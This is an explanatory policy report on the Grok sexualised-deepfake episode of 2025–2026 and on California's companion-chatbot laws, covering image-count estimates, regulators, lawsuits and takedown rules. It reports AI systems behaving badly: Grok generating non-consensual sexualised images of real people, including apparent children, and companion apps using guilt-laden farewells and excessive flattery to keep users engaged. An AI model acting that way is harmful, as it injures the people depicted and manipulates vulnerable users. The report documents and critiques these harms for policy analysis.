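In late 2025 and January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. Unlike the teenagers in the ChatGPT and Character.AI lawsuits, who had chosen to use a chatbot, the people in these photographs may never have opened Grok. They could not protect themselves by changing a setting or switching to a safer product, so they depended on whatever protection xAI, the social network X or a government provided.

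### The rules and what Grok produced

xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited users from sexualising children and from depicting real people in a pornographic manner. X, which Musk also controls and which lets its users call on Grok in their posts, prohibited sharing intimate images without the consent of the people in them. These rules covered the worst of the harm. They were less clear about a picture that puts a stranger in a bikini, which can be humiliating without being pornographic.

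On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Users had Grok undress people and put them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that some of the altered pictures were of children, and that some of those showed the children suffering physical harm.

X at first responded by threatening its users, announcing through its Safety account in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This rule applied to the people who asked for the images and placed no duty on the company whose model made them.

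The company had little commercial reason to go further. It bore almost none of the harm to strangers, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk praised X's user growth while the images were spreading. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

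### Counting the images

Several researchers estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced, either during the episode or soon after. Bouchaud (2026) analysed images for the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a full day of Grok's posts for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the group's raw counts.

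| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 – January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh | One day of Grok's posts on X | Early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | January 1–7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
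| CCDH | 20,000, sampled at random from 4.6 million | December 29 – January 8 | 65% were sexualised (about 3 million), and 0.5% were sexualised and probably showed children (about 23,000) |

CCDH's sampling error is small for the first of its figures. It classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised, so the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points,

or about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children rests on only 101 images. Chance could easily have made that number anything from about 81 to 121, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

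Mistakes in classification could matter more. CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and it is often hard to tell whether a person in a picture is 17 or 19. If the sorting wrongly labelled just one in 1,000 of the other images as showing a sexualised child, and nobody caught the mistakes, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Vergnolle describes the result as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the central estimate, and some of the pictures might not meet the legal definition.

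The two large totals are closer than they look. At CCDH's daily rate, nine days would have produced about 2.5 million images, compared with the New York Times's 1.8 million. The Times counted only images of women, and heise's *Analyses* describes the newspaper's figure as conservative.

Both totals count images rather than victims, and one person may appear in hundreds of them. CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented (Particle News, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*). But if only a tenth of CCDH's estimated 3 million images were non-consensual, that would still be 300,000 in eleven days.

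### From a paywall to a block

On January 9, X limited the feature to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images and made abusers easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still use it. On January 14, X added technical restrictions on edits that undress real people. It also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Part of the protection therefore depended on local law.

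X built these restrictions under outside pressure within 16 days of the launch, and could presumably have built them beforehand. Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, and Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries where regulators acted. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* reports that X moved beyond the paywall under pressure from European regulators. A usage rule had been in force throughout, but X added the design limit only when governments threatened to act.

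There is little evidence on whether the block worked. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported in January that the separate Grok app still undressed real people after X had restricted the feature. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. That finding is harder to interpret because the images may have been made before the block.

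A better test would be to repeat CCDH's random sample after January 14 and compare the rates. Even a block that stopped 99% of attempts would have let through 30,000 images if users had tried to make the same 3 million. Outside researchers may struggle to run this test. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his group, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the site, a problem he says goes far beyond Grok.

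### Investigations that remain open

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but said the investigation would continue. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block the site.

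Nine months later, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, explains that it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. The problem had little to do with Grok, but the fix was a definite improvement that a voluntary rule had not produced.

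The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* Vergnolle cites a March *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the case will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to do this. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

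X had published three annual risk reports under that law, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X had a binding duty, backed by fines, but still decided for itself which parts of its service to examine. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, has a similar weakness because it lets each company choose its own thresholds and tests. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave out services they have integrated, and thinks Europe needs to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones.

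### Lawsuits by and for people outside the product

On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that both cases rely on state consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" that could produce nudity.

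SpaceXSI replied that such images have no place on X or in Grok, that it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that the people who make them should face prosecution. xAI had taken the same position in July, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was then facing lawsuits arguing that the company itself was responsible. Both arguments could be right, since the law can hold a user responsible for requesting such material and a company responsible for a product that readily produced it.

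Some of the people in the images have also sued. Three teenagers in Tennessee brought one case, and Harrison Dupré reports that abusers had used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos. A survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photos of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok produced.

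These claimants have two advantages over the Raine and Garcia families. They never accepted the terms of use, so the company cannot argue that they broke those terms. They may also find it easier to show causation, because a record of the request and the image can tie the harm directly to Grok.

Victims' main problem is finding out what happened. A woman whose picture circulates in a group chat may never see it, and if she does, she may not know which tool made it. If, hypothetically, each person in the images suffers $10,000 of harm but only one in 200 learns enough to sue and win, the company expects to pay $50 per person. State lawsuits partly solve this, because an attorney general does not need every victim to come forward.

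### A rule, a design limit and a takedown duty

The episode lets readers compare three measures against the same harm. A takedown duty is a legal obligation to remove an image after somebody reports it.

| | Usage rule | Design limit | Takedown duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it acts** | After a user breaks it | Before the image exists | After the image is online |
| **Who has to start it** | The company, by finding the user | The company, by building the block | Usually the victim |
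| **What it can achieve** | Deter users who fear punishment | Stop most attempts at once | Limit how many people see the image |
| **Where it fails** | Anonymous users and weak enforcement | Gaps in the block and other tools | Fast-spreading images and private copies |

How much a takedown prevents depends on how quickly people see the image. In a hypothetical case where half of an image's remaining views happen every 12 hours, a platform that removes it 48 hours after posting is too late to prevent 94% of the views. If the victim takes two days to find the image and the platform removes it 48 hours after she reports it, the figure is over 99%. But on an obscure site where half of the remaining views happen every 30 days, removal 48 hours after posting prevents about 95% of views. Takedown is therefore much better at preventing views over the following years than at protecting the victim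 on the day an image goes viral.

A design limit avoids this problem but may block lawful uses, because a model usually cannot detect whether the person in a photo has consented. An adult who wants a sexualised picture of herself would be refused. That loss seems small compared with the harm, but a badly drafted law could block far more. Minnesota has passed a ban on "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people, and xAI has sued to stop it on free-speech grounds. Masnick (2026) condemns both the tools and Grok's part in promoting them, but thinks xAI is right about the law, which he calls "ridiculously overbroad". A ban limited to realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented would be easier to defend.

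### The Take It Down Act

The United States chose to make platforms take down such images and to make publishing them a crime. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, but platforms had a year to prepare, so the takedown duty did not yet apply when Grok's images spread in January.

Platforms that host users' content must now give people a way to report intimate images shared without their consent, including AI-made ones. They must remove the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). The FTC has enforced this since May 19, 2026, and platforms can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Victims cannot collect that money, but they can report a platform that misses the deadline, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

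The law covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would probably fall outside it. A victim may also have to report a cropped copy separately, because it is not identical to the picture already reported.

In May, the FTC sent reminders to 15 large companies, including X, and warned 12 websites offering nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for requesting removal. A takedown duty has limits, because such a site could resolve the FTC's objection by adding a request form and honouring requests while continuing to produce images.

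The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December, but prosecutors have gone further against individuals. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison in the first sentencing under the Act. His crimes also involved real images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for a single fake.

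Free-speech advocates worry that platforms will remove lawful material. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, compares the Act's incentives to those of American copyright law, under which platforms often remove whatever somebody complains about, according to Machine Herald's *FTC Begins Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act One Year After Enactment* (2026). The arithmetic supports her. Suppose that a platform thinks a request has a 10% chance of being valid, and that the FTC would penalise one wrongful refusal in 100. Keeping the image then has an expected cost of

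0.1 × 0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $53.

If a careful review costs $60 and deleting a post costs almost nothing, the platform will delete reported posts without reviewing them. Someone could then get a news photo or political satire removed by falsely reporting it.

Supporters can reply that intimate images are easier to recognise than copyright violations, and that a wrongly deleted post can be restored, while a victim cannot make people forget an image they have seen. Those are good reasons to accept some errors, but not to omit a protection that copyright law has, a formal way for the person who posted the material to contest its removal. Adding one to the Act, with a penalty for knowingly false reports, would answer much of the objection, and the contested image could stay down during the dispute.

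In September, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), told companies that within weeks they would need systems to stop illegal intimate images, including deepfakes, from circulating on their platforms. If platforms do this well, victims will no longer have to find every image themselves. But automatic detection can also remove lawful images, and at a larger scale.

### Models that anyone can download

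An open-weight image model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with a suitable computer can run it privately and alter it, which weakens each of the three measures in a different way.

A usage rule remains only as a sentence in the licence. The developer cannot see what people make or suspend their accounts, and will rarely learn whom to sue.

Someone running a downloaded model can remove its design limits, such as a filter that checks requests or finished images. Developers can also leave explicit material out of the training data, so the model never learns to produce it well. That should be harder to undo, but other people can train the model further and publish the result. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, whereas X could change Grok for every user in a day.

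A takedown duty is the least affected, because it applies to the site that hosts an image, whichever model made it. But it does not cover images that people keep on their own computers or share privately.

It would be a mistake to conclude that limits on products like Grok are pointless. Dedicated undressing sites existed long before December 2025, yet Bloomberg reported that X became a top site for such images within about two weeks of the launch. Most of those users had apparently not gone to the trouble of using another tool. If a block stops a share *b* of attempts and a share *d* of the blocked users succeed elsewhere, it prevents

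*b* × (1 − *d*)

of the images. With *b* at 95% and *d* at 10%, that is about 86%. If an equally easy alternative raises *d* to 60%, it falls to 38%.

Much therefore depends on keeping the alternatives hard to use. Most people who want such an image will look for a website or app rather than run a model themselves. Governments can put pressure on the hosting, payment and advertising companies that those services need. In June, the US Justice Department seized domains that had published fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has prohibited nudification tools since December 2, 2026, but NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular sites still accessible there a day later. One day is too short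 to judge a ban, but if the sites are still up in the spring, the law will mainly have restrained companies that were already willing to obey it.

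## California's chatbot laws and limits on product design

Under pressure, X introduced a block on undressing real people, but no US law required X to keep it. California now requires some comparable limits for chatbots. SB 243 has been in force since January 2026, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Both laws cover everyday conversations, unlike SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk. Companies must now provide several safeguards that they used to offer voluntarily, though there is much less evidence that those safeguards prevent harm.

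### SB 243, duty by duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a company can't avoid the law by marketing its chatbot as a homework helper. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, says that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. SB 243 exempts bots that only do customer service or office work, game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

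| Duty | Who benefits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure.** Tell users that they are talking to AI. | Known minors always, and adults if a reasonable person would be misled | Most people who open a companion app already know |
| **Break reminders.** At least every three hours, suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. | Known minors | A child who stops after two hours and 50 minutes never sees one |
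| **Sexual content.** Take reasonable measures against explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. | Known minors | Leaves out much written sexual roleplay |
| **Crisis protocol.** Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to crisis services. | Everyone | Sets no minimum success rate |
| **Annual reports.** From July 2027, tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals the chatbot made and which protocols the company uses. | Everyone, indirectly | Does not count the crises the chatbot missed |
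| **Suitability notice.** Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. | Families who read it | Leaves the product unchanged |
| **Right to sue.** Pay injured people their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. | Anyone a violation has injured | The person has to prove the injury |

The crisis protocol is probably the most valuable duty. It covers adults, who made up many of the alleged victims in the California cases against OpenAI. A company may not operate a companion chatbot without one, but it is unclear how well the protocol has to work. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT gave no hotline, professional or medical resource in about a quarter of the cases that warranted one. OpenAI could say that it still maintains a protocol, and a court would have to decide whether one that fails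 so often is enough.

The annual reports will be hard to interpret because they count referrals but not crisis conversations. If one company referred users in 90% of 10,000 crisis conversations and another in 15% of 60,000, the state would publish the same number for both, 9,000 referrals. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, would have made companies count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count would have been especially useful because it measures something the chatbot did wrong.

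### The laws of September 2026

Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety on September 10 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The following are the most relevant to product design and liability.

| Bill | What it does |
|---|---|
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Limits what companion chatbots can do with users under 18 |
| SB 867 | Imposes a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16 |
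| AB 1709 | Makes social media companies remove "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, for users under 16 or exclude those users |
| AB 2 | Makes large social media companies liable for negligently harming children, with penalties of up to $1 million per child |
| AB 1856 | Expands the state's system for telling apps how old a user is |

Newsom also signed two bills on AI auditors that week, SB 813 and AB 1405. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported both bills and that auditors will have to be financially independent of the companies they audit. This requirement fills one of the gaps that auditors identified in the White House accord.

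Adam's Law contains the most detailed design limits for chatbots. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for everyone under 18:

- one hour in a single continuous session;
- two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots;
- no push notifications;
- no memory of earlier conversations, with looser rules for users aged 16 and 17.

Only a parent can change the defaults, which stay on if no parent has linked an account. This solves a problem with ChatGPT's parental controls, which have no effect unless a family sets them up.

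The one-hour limit also addresses a weakness OpenAI has acknowledged, which is that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. But the law sets no minimum break between sessions, so most of the protection will have to come from the daily limit. A child could also get six hours a day by switching between apps from three different operators.

The looser memory rules apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group Adam Raine was in when he died. A company can let these users return to stored conversations if it does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. It can also turn on fuller memory by default if it has effective controls to stop its safeguards from getting worse. There is a reasonable case for these rules, since a student may want to continue last week's physics lesson, but they leave more to the company's judgment in the age group where at least one of the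 alleged failures happened.

### Crisis alerts and forbidden behaviour

When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute requires it to notify the parent on a linked account, give the child a quick way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. A company that provides the crisis link therefore does not have to alert a parent, contrary to Lecher's report that companies will have to do so when a chatbot detects such a threat. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

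A company that does send alerts must withhold any alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm. That exception would matter to a child with an abusive parent, like the 14-year-old in the Institute's test.

The law also requires reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. Some concern physical danger, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Many concern the chatbot's relationship with the user, including claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks, and telling a child to hide their use from a parent.

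Several of these measures resemble OpenAI's voluntary rules for teenagers, which ChatGPT often failed to follow in testing. But every operator serving Californian children will have to take such measures, and a company can't remove the duty by editing its own guidelines. Testers can also identify romantic interest much more easily than "excessive praise", which depends on context.

### Enforcement and start dates

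From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and reasonably reduce the risks it finds. The first outside audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's public launch if that is later, and further audits generally follow every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

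That exemption is large. Even if Character.AI had earned as much every month as it did in its best month, its total for the year would have been only about $64 million, so it would not have needed an audit until 2032.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. In the earlier example of a $10 million precaution, the fine had to exceed $35 million if the regulator caught one offender in five. A single negligent violation could bring a fine of that size if it affected 7,000 children. If it affected 100,000, the maximum would be $500 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. For an app with 1,000 young Californian users, the maximum would be $5 million, so the fines deter small companies less, and these companies are also the last to face audits.

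Families can sue for actual damages if a breach of the rules on crises, defaults, AI notices or chatbot behaviour harms a child. They can't use this new right to sue over a missing risk assessment. Emotional harm has to amount to serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum award, unlike under SB 243. Parents will still have to prove causation, as in the Raine and Garcia cases. Adam's Law may help them by requiring companies, after certain crises, to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years.

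Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no delayed date for the deletion. According to GovBuddy, most California laws take effect on the following January 1, so the deletion would take effect in January 2027. The replacement duties do not begin until July 1. For the six months in between, California law will apparently require neither the old reminders nor the new time limits. The practical loss could be small, because SB 243's crisis protocol remains in force and companies may keep the reminders voluntarily.

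### The stricter bill of 2025

Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviours, including encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025).

Newsom said this could amount to a total ban for minors. He had a serious point, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never say a particular thing. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every million conversations, and minors have ten million conversations with it each week. It will do so about ten times a week, so the behaviour is foreseeable, though very rare. Just to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need to run about three million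 tests without a failure.

Adam's Law requires the company to take reasonable measures, and ten failures a week would not automatically violate it. This keeps chatbots available to teenagers, but families and prosecutors will have to argue over what was reasonable. Supporters of the older bill could reply that companies could still have built much narrower chatbots for children or excluded minors, as Character.AI did from open-ended chat.

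The choice depends partly on how much good these chatbots do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites figures from Minnesota's attorney general showing that roughly half of teenagers have used companion chatbots and 11% use them daily. It also cites research in which users value having someone to talk to during stress or loss. California did accept a temporary but outright ban on chatbot toys. Children lose less from that ban because they can still play with toys that have no chatbot.

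### Industry's part in the drafting

Industry groups influenced SB 243. Early versions required regular independent audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter from TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, which said that legislators removed this requirement "following industry engagement". Common Sense Media withdrew its support for the bill over "industry-friendly exemptions", as quoted by ArcaMax. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the group also blamed tech lobbying for the failure of AB 1064.

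A few months later, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes". The sponsors halted the effort, but legislators built on its framework in SB 1119. OpenAI supported the final bill. It had already built parental controls and teen settings, so the law would impose much of the same expense on its rivals.

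The text changed considerably between late June and September.

| Subject | Draft of June 25 | Signed law | Who had pushed for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year | Generally every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 | Industry objected to the cost, and Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, suggested the two-year cycle |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context | Industry wanted a list of specific conduct |
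| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Not listed | Industry called the penalties excessive |
| Simulated romance | No separate ban | Reasonable measures to prevent it | Child-safety groups and a teachers' union wanted limits on simulated intimacy |
| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off by default | TechNet had opposed even the limited hours |

Requests that came before an amendment didn't necessarily cause it, but the table suggests that industry did better on audits and penalties, and child-safety groups did better on what chatbots may do. The June draft had also required companies to notify parents with linked accounts within 12 hours when a child was at substantial risk. The final version made a major concession, whoever obtained it, by letting companies choose between an alert and a crisis link.

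### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Disclosure can have a large effect when people do not know they are talking to a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, ran a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

People who open a companion app usually know that the character is software, but they can become attached to it anyway, as Sewell Setzer allegedly did despite Character.AI's notice.

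Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that compulsory reminders may harm some users. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them, so reminding them of this could encourage them to disclose more. Isolated users could find it painful to be reminded that their only source of comfort is not real. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that a reminder of the separation could reinforce suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own world.

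This argument is based on research into how people relate to chatbots, not on a trial of SB 243's reminders. Experiments on labels make part of it plausible. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants were shown supportive replies written by AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

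A reminder could make a chatbot less comforting, but whether that is good depends on what the user does next. A teenager who feels less attached might call a friend, or might feel worse if there is nobody to call. The labelling experiments did not follow people in either situation. SB 243 also combines two messages, one suggesting a break and one saying that the chatbot is not human. If the second is risky for some users, a company could test the break reminder alone, but the law currently requires it to show both to users it knows are minors.

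Adam's Law keeps the disclosure and requires chatbots to repeat it periodically in language suited to children. The time limits would make SB 243's three-hour reminder redundant in most cases, because a one-hour session would end before the reminder appeared.

### Time limits and loneliness

The best-known trial of chatbot use and loneliness is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. Each group had one of three kinds of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

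The first version of the paper reported some differences between the groups, but a revised analysis found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. With about 327 people using each kind of chatbot, a simple comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly

2.8 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations,

so the trial could easily have missed smaller effects. (Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would make it somewhat more sensitive.)

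People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures. This fits the case for a time limit but does not establish it, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonelier people may use chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots in general increase loneliness.

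Participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day. California's two-hour limit is roughly 24 times that, so it would have restricted hardly anyone in the trial. The limit is meant for much heavier users, and the trial provides little evidence about them. All the participants were also adults. A more useful trial would assign heavy teenage users to daily limits of one, two or four hours, then measure their sleep, loneliness, contact with friends and use of rival apps.

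### Chatbots that discourage goodbyes

The experimental evidence is stronger for restricting particular engagement tricks. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells across popular companion apps. In 37% of them, the app replied with an emotionally manipulative message. Some messages appealed to guilt, and others hinted that the user would miss something by leaving.

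The researchers then reproduced these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Users stayed mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Those who stay because they are angry probably aren't getting anything valuable, which weakens the objection that a ban would take away a useful feature.

At most, people sent 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, but the starting number was low because most people who say goodbye soon stop writing. An average of 0.25 messages, for example, would rise to 3.5. The experiments did not measure whether the extra minutes increased loneliness or self-harm. The tactics also made participants more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that used them might lose money in the long run.

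Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. A tester can say goodbye to the chatbot 1,000 times and count the replies that do either, so this rule is much easier to check than a general duty to protect wellbeing.

Some evidence also supports the case against flattery. In a *Science* study summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After even one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a conflict with another person. They also tended to trust such chatbots more, so companies have a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

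### Whether the laws reduce harm

No one seems to have studied yet whether California's chatbot laws have reduced suicide, self-harm or any other injury. Adam's Law can't be studied this way yet because its main duties start in July 2027. When TechNet opposed the new bill, it said there was "no empirical record" of whether SB 243's framework was working. The lack of evidence is a good reason to collect some, but a weak reason to delay every stronger rule, because the evidence may not arrive soon.

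Detecting an effect would take a very large trial. Suppose that 1% of teenage users mention self-harm to a chatbot each month and that a safeguard reduces this to 0.9%. A standard rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average rate and *d* the difference. With *p* at 0.0095 and *d* at 0.001, that is about 150,000 teenagers in each group. OpenAI could run such a trial, but a university without the company's cooperation could not. Deaths are far rarer and would require even more people.

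California could learn about some of the law's effects by comparing its teenagers with similar teenagers in states without such a law. But a company may introduce the same limits nationwide because one product is cheaper to maintain than several. The comparison would then show no difference even if the law had protected teenagers in every state.

### Age checks

A limit for minors works only if the company knows which users are minors. Adam's Law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the children's protections to everyone, according to the summary by Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026). This requirement has no delayed start, so it appears to begin in January 2027.

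For the first option, companies rely mainly on a system created by an earlier law, AB 1043. Operating systems and app stores ask for a user's age during account setup, then tell each app which of four age brackets the user is in. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* reports that Google and Meta supported the law, and that Utah, Texas and Louisiana have stricter laws that require app stores to verify ages.

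This is much less intrusive than giving every chatbot company a passport photo. It also lets a parent enter the child's age once instead of in every app. But a teenager who sets up a phone alone can enter a false age, and a child who borrows a parent's laptop may look like an adult.

If companies add their own age estimates, they will misclassify some adults. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and a model identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would correctly flag 90 minors and wrongly flag 45 adults, so a third of the people moved to the teen version would be adults. Those adults would have to accept the limits or prove their age, perhaps with an identity document.

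A company that does not want to check ages can treat every user as a child. That protects privacy, but adults would get the two-hour limit by default, and the company could lift it only if it actually knew they were adults. Few general-purpose services are likely to choose this, but it may suit a small app whose features are harmless for everybody.

### A duty of care or a list of rules

Some advocates want the law to impose a broad duty of care on chatbot companies and require them to test for danger before release. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states wrote to the main developers asking for pre-release safety tests, independent evaluation and procedures for recalling a dangerous model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an assemblymember who helped write Adam's Law, compared chatbots to cribs and car seats, which society expects to be safe before a child uses them.

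A broad duty has the advantage of covering dangers nobody listed. If a new voice feature proves unusually addictive, a company can't defend itself by saying that no rule mentioned voices. Adam's Law imposes a limited version of this duty by requiring companies to assess foreseeable harms to children before release and take reasonable steps against them. But families can't use the new right to sue over that duty, so its effect will depend on whether public prosecutors enforce it.

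Industry groups object to both vague duties and precise rules. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that "severe" psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much. TechNet complained that fixed time limits were too rigid for general-purpose assistants, including those a 17-year-old might use for schoolwork. These objections reflect a real trade-off between clarity and flexibility, and not necessarily opposition to any rule.

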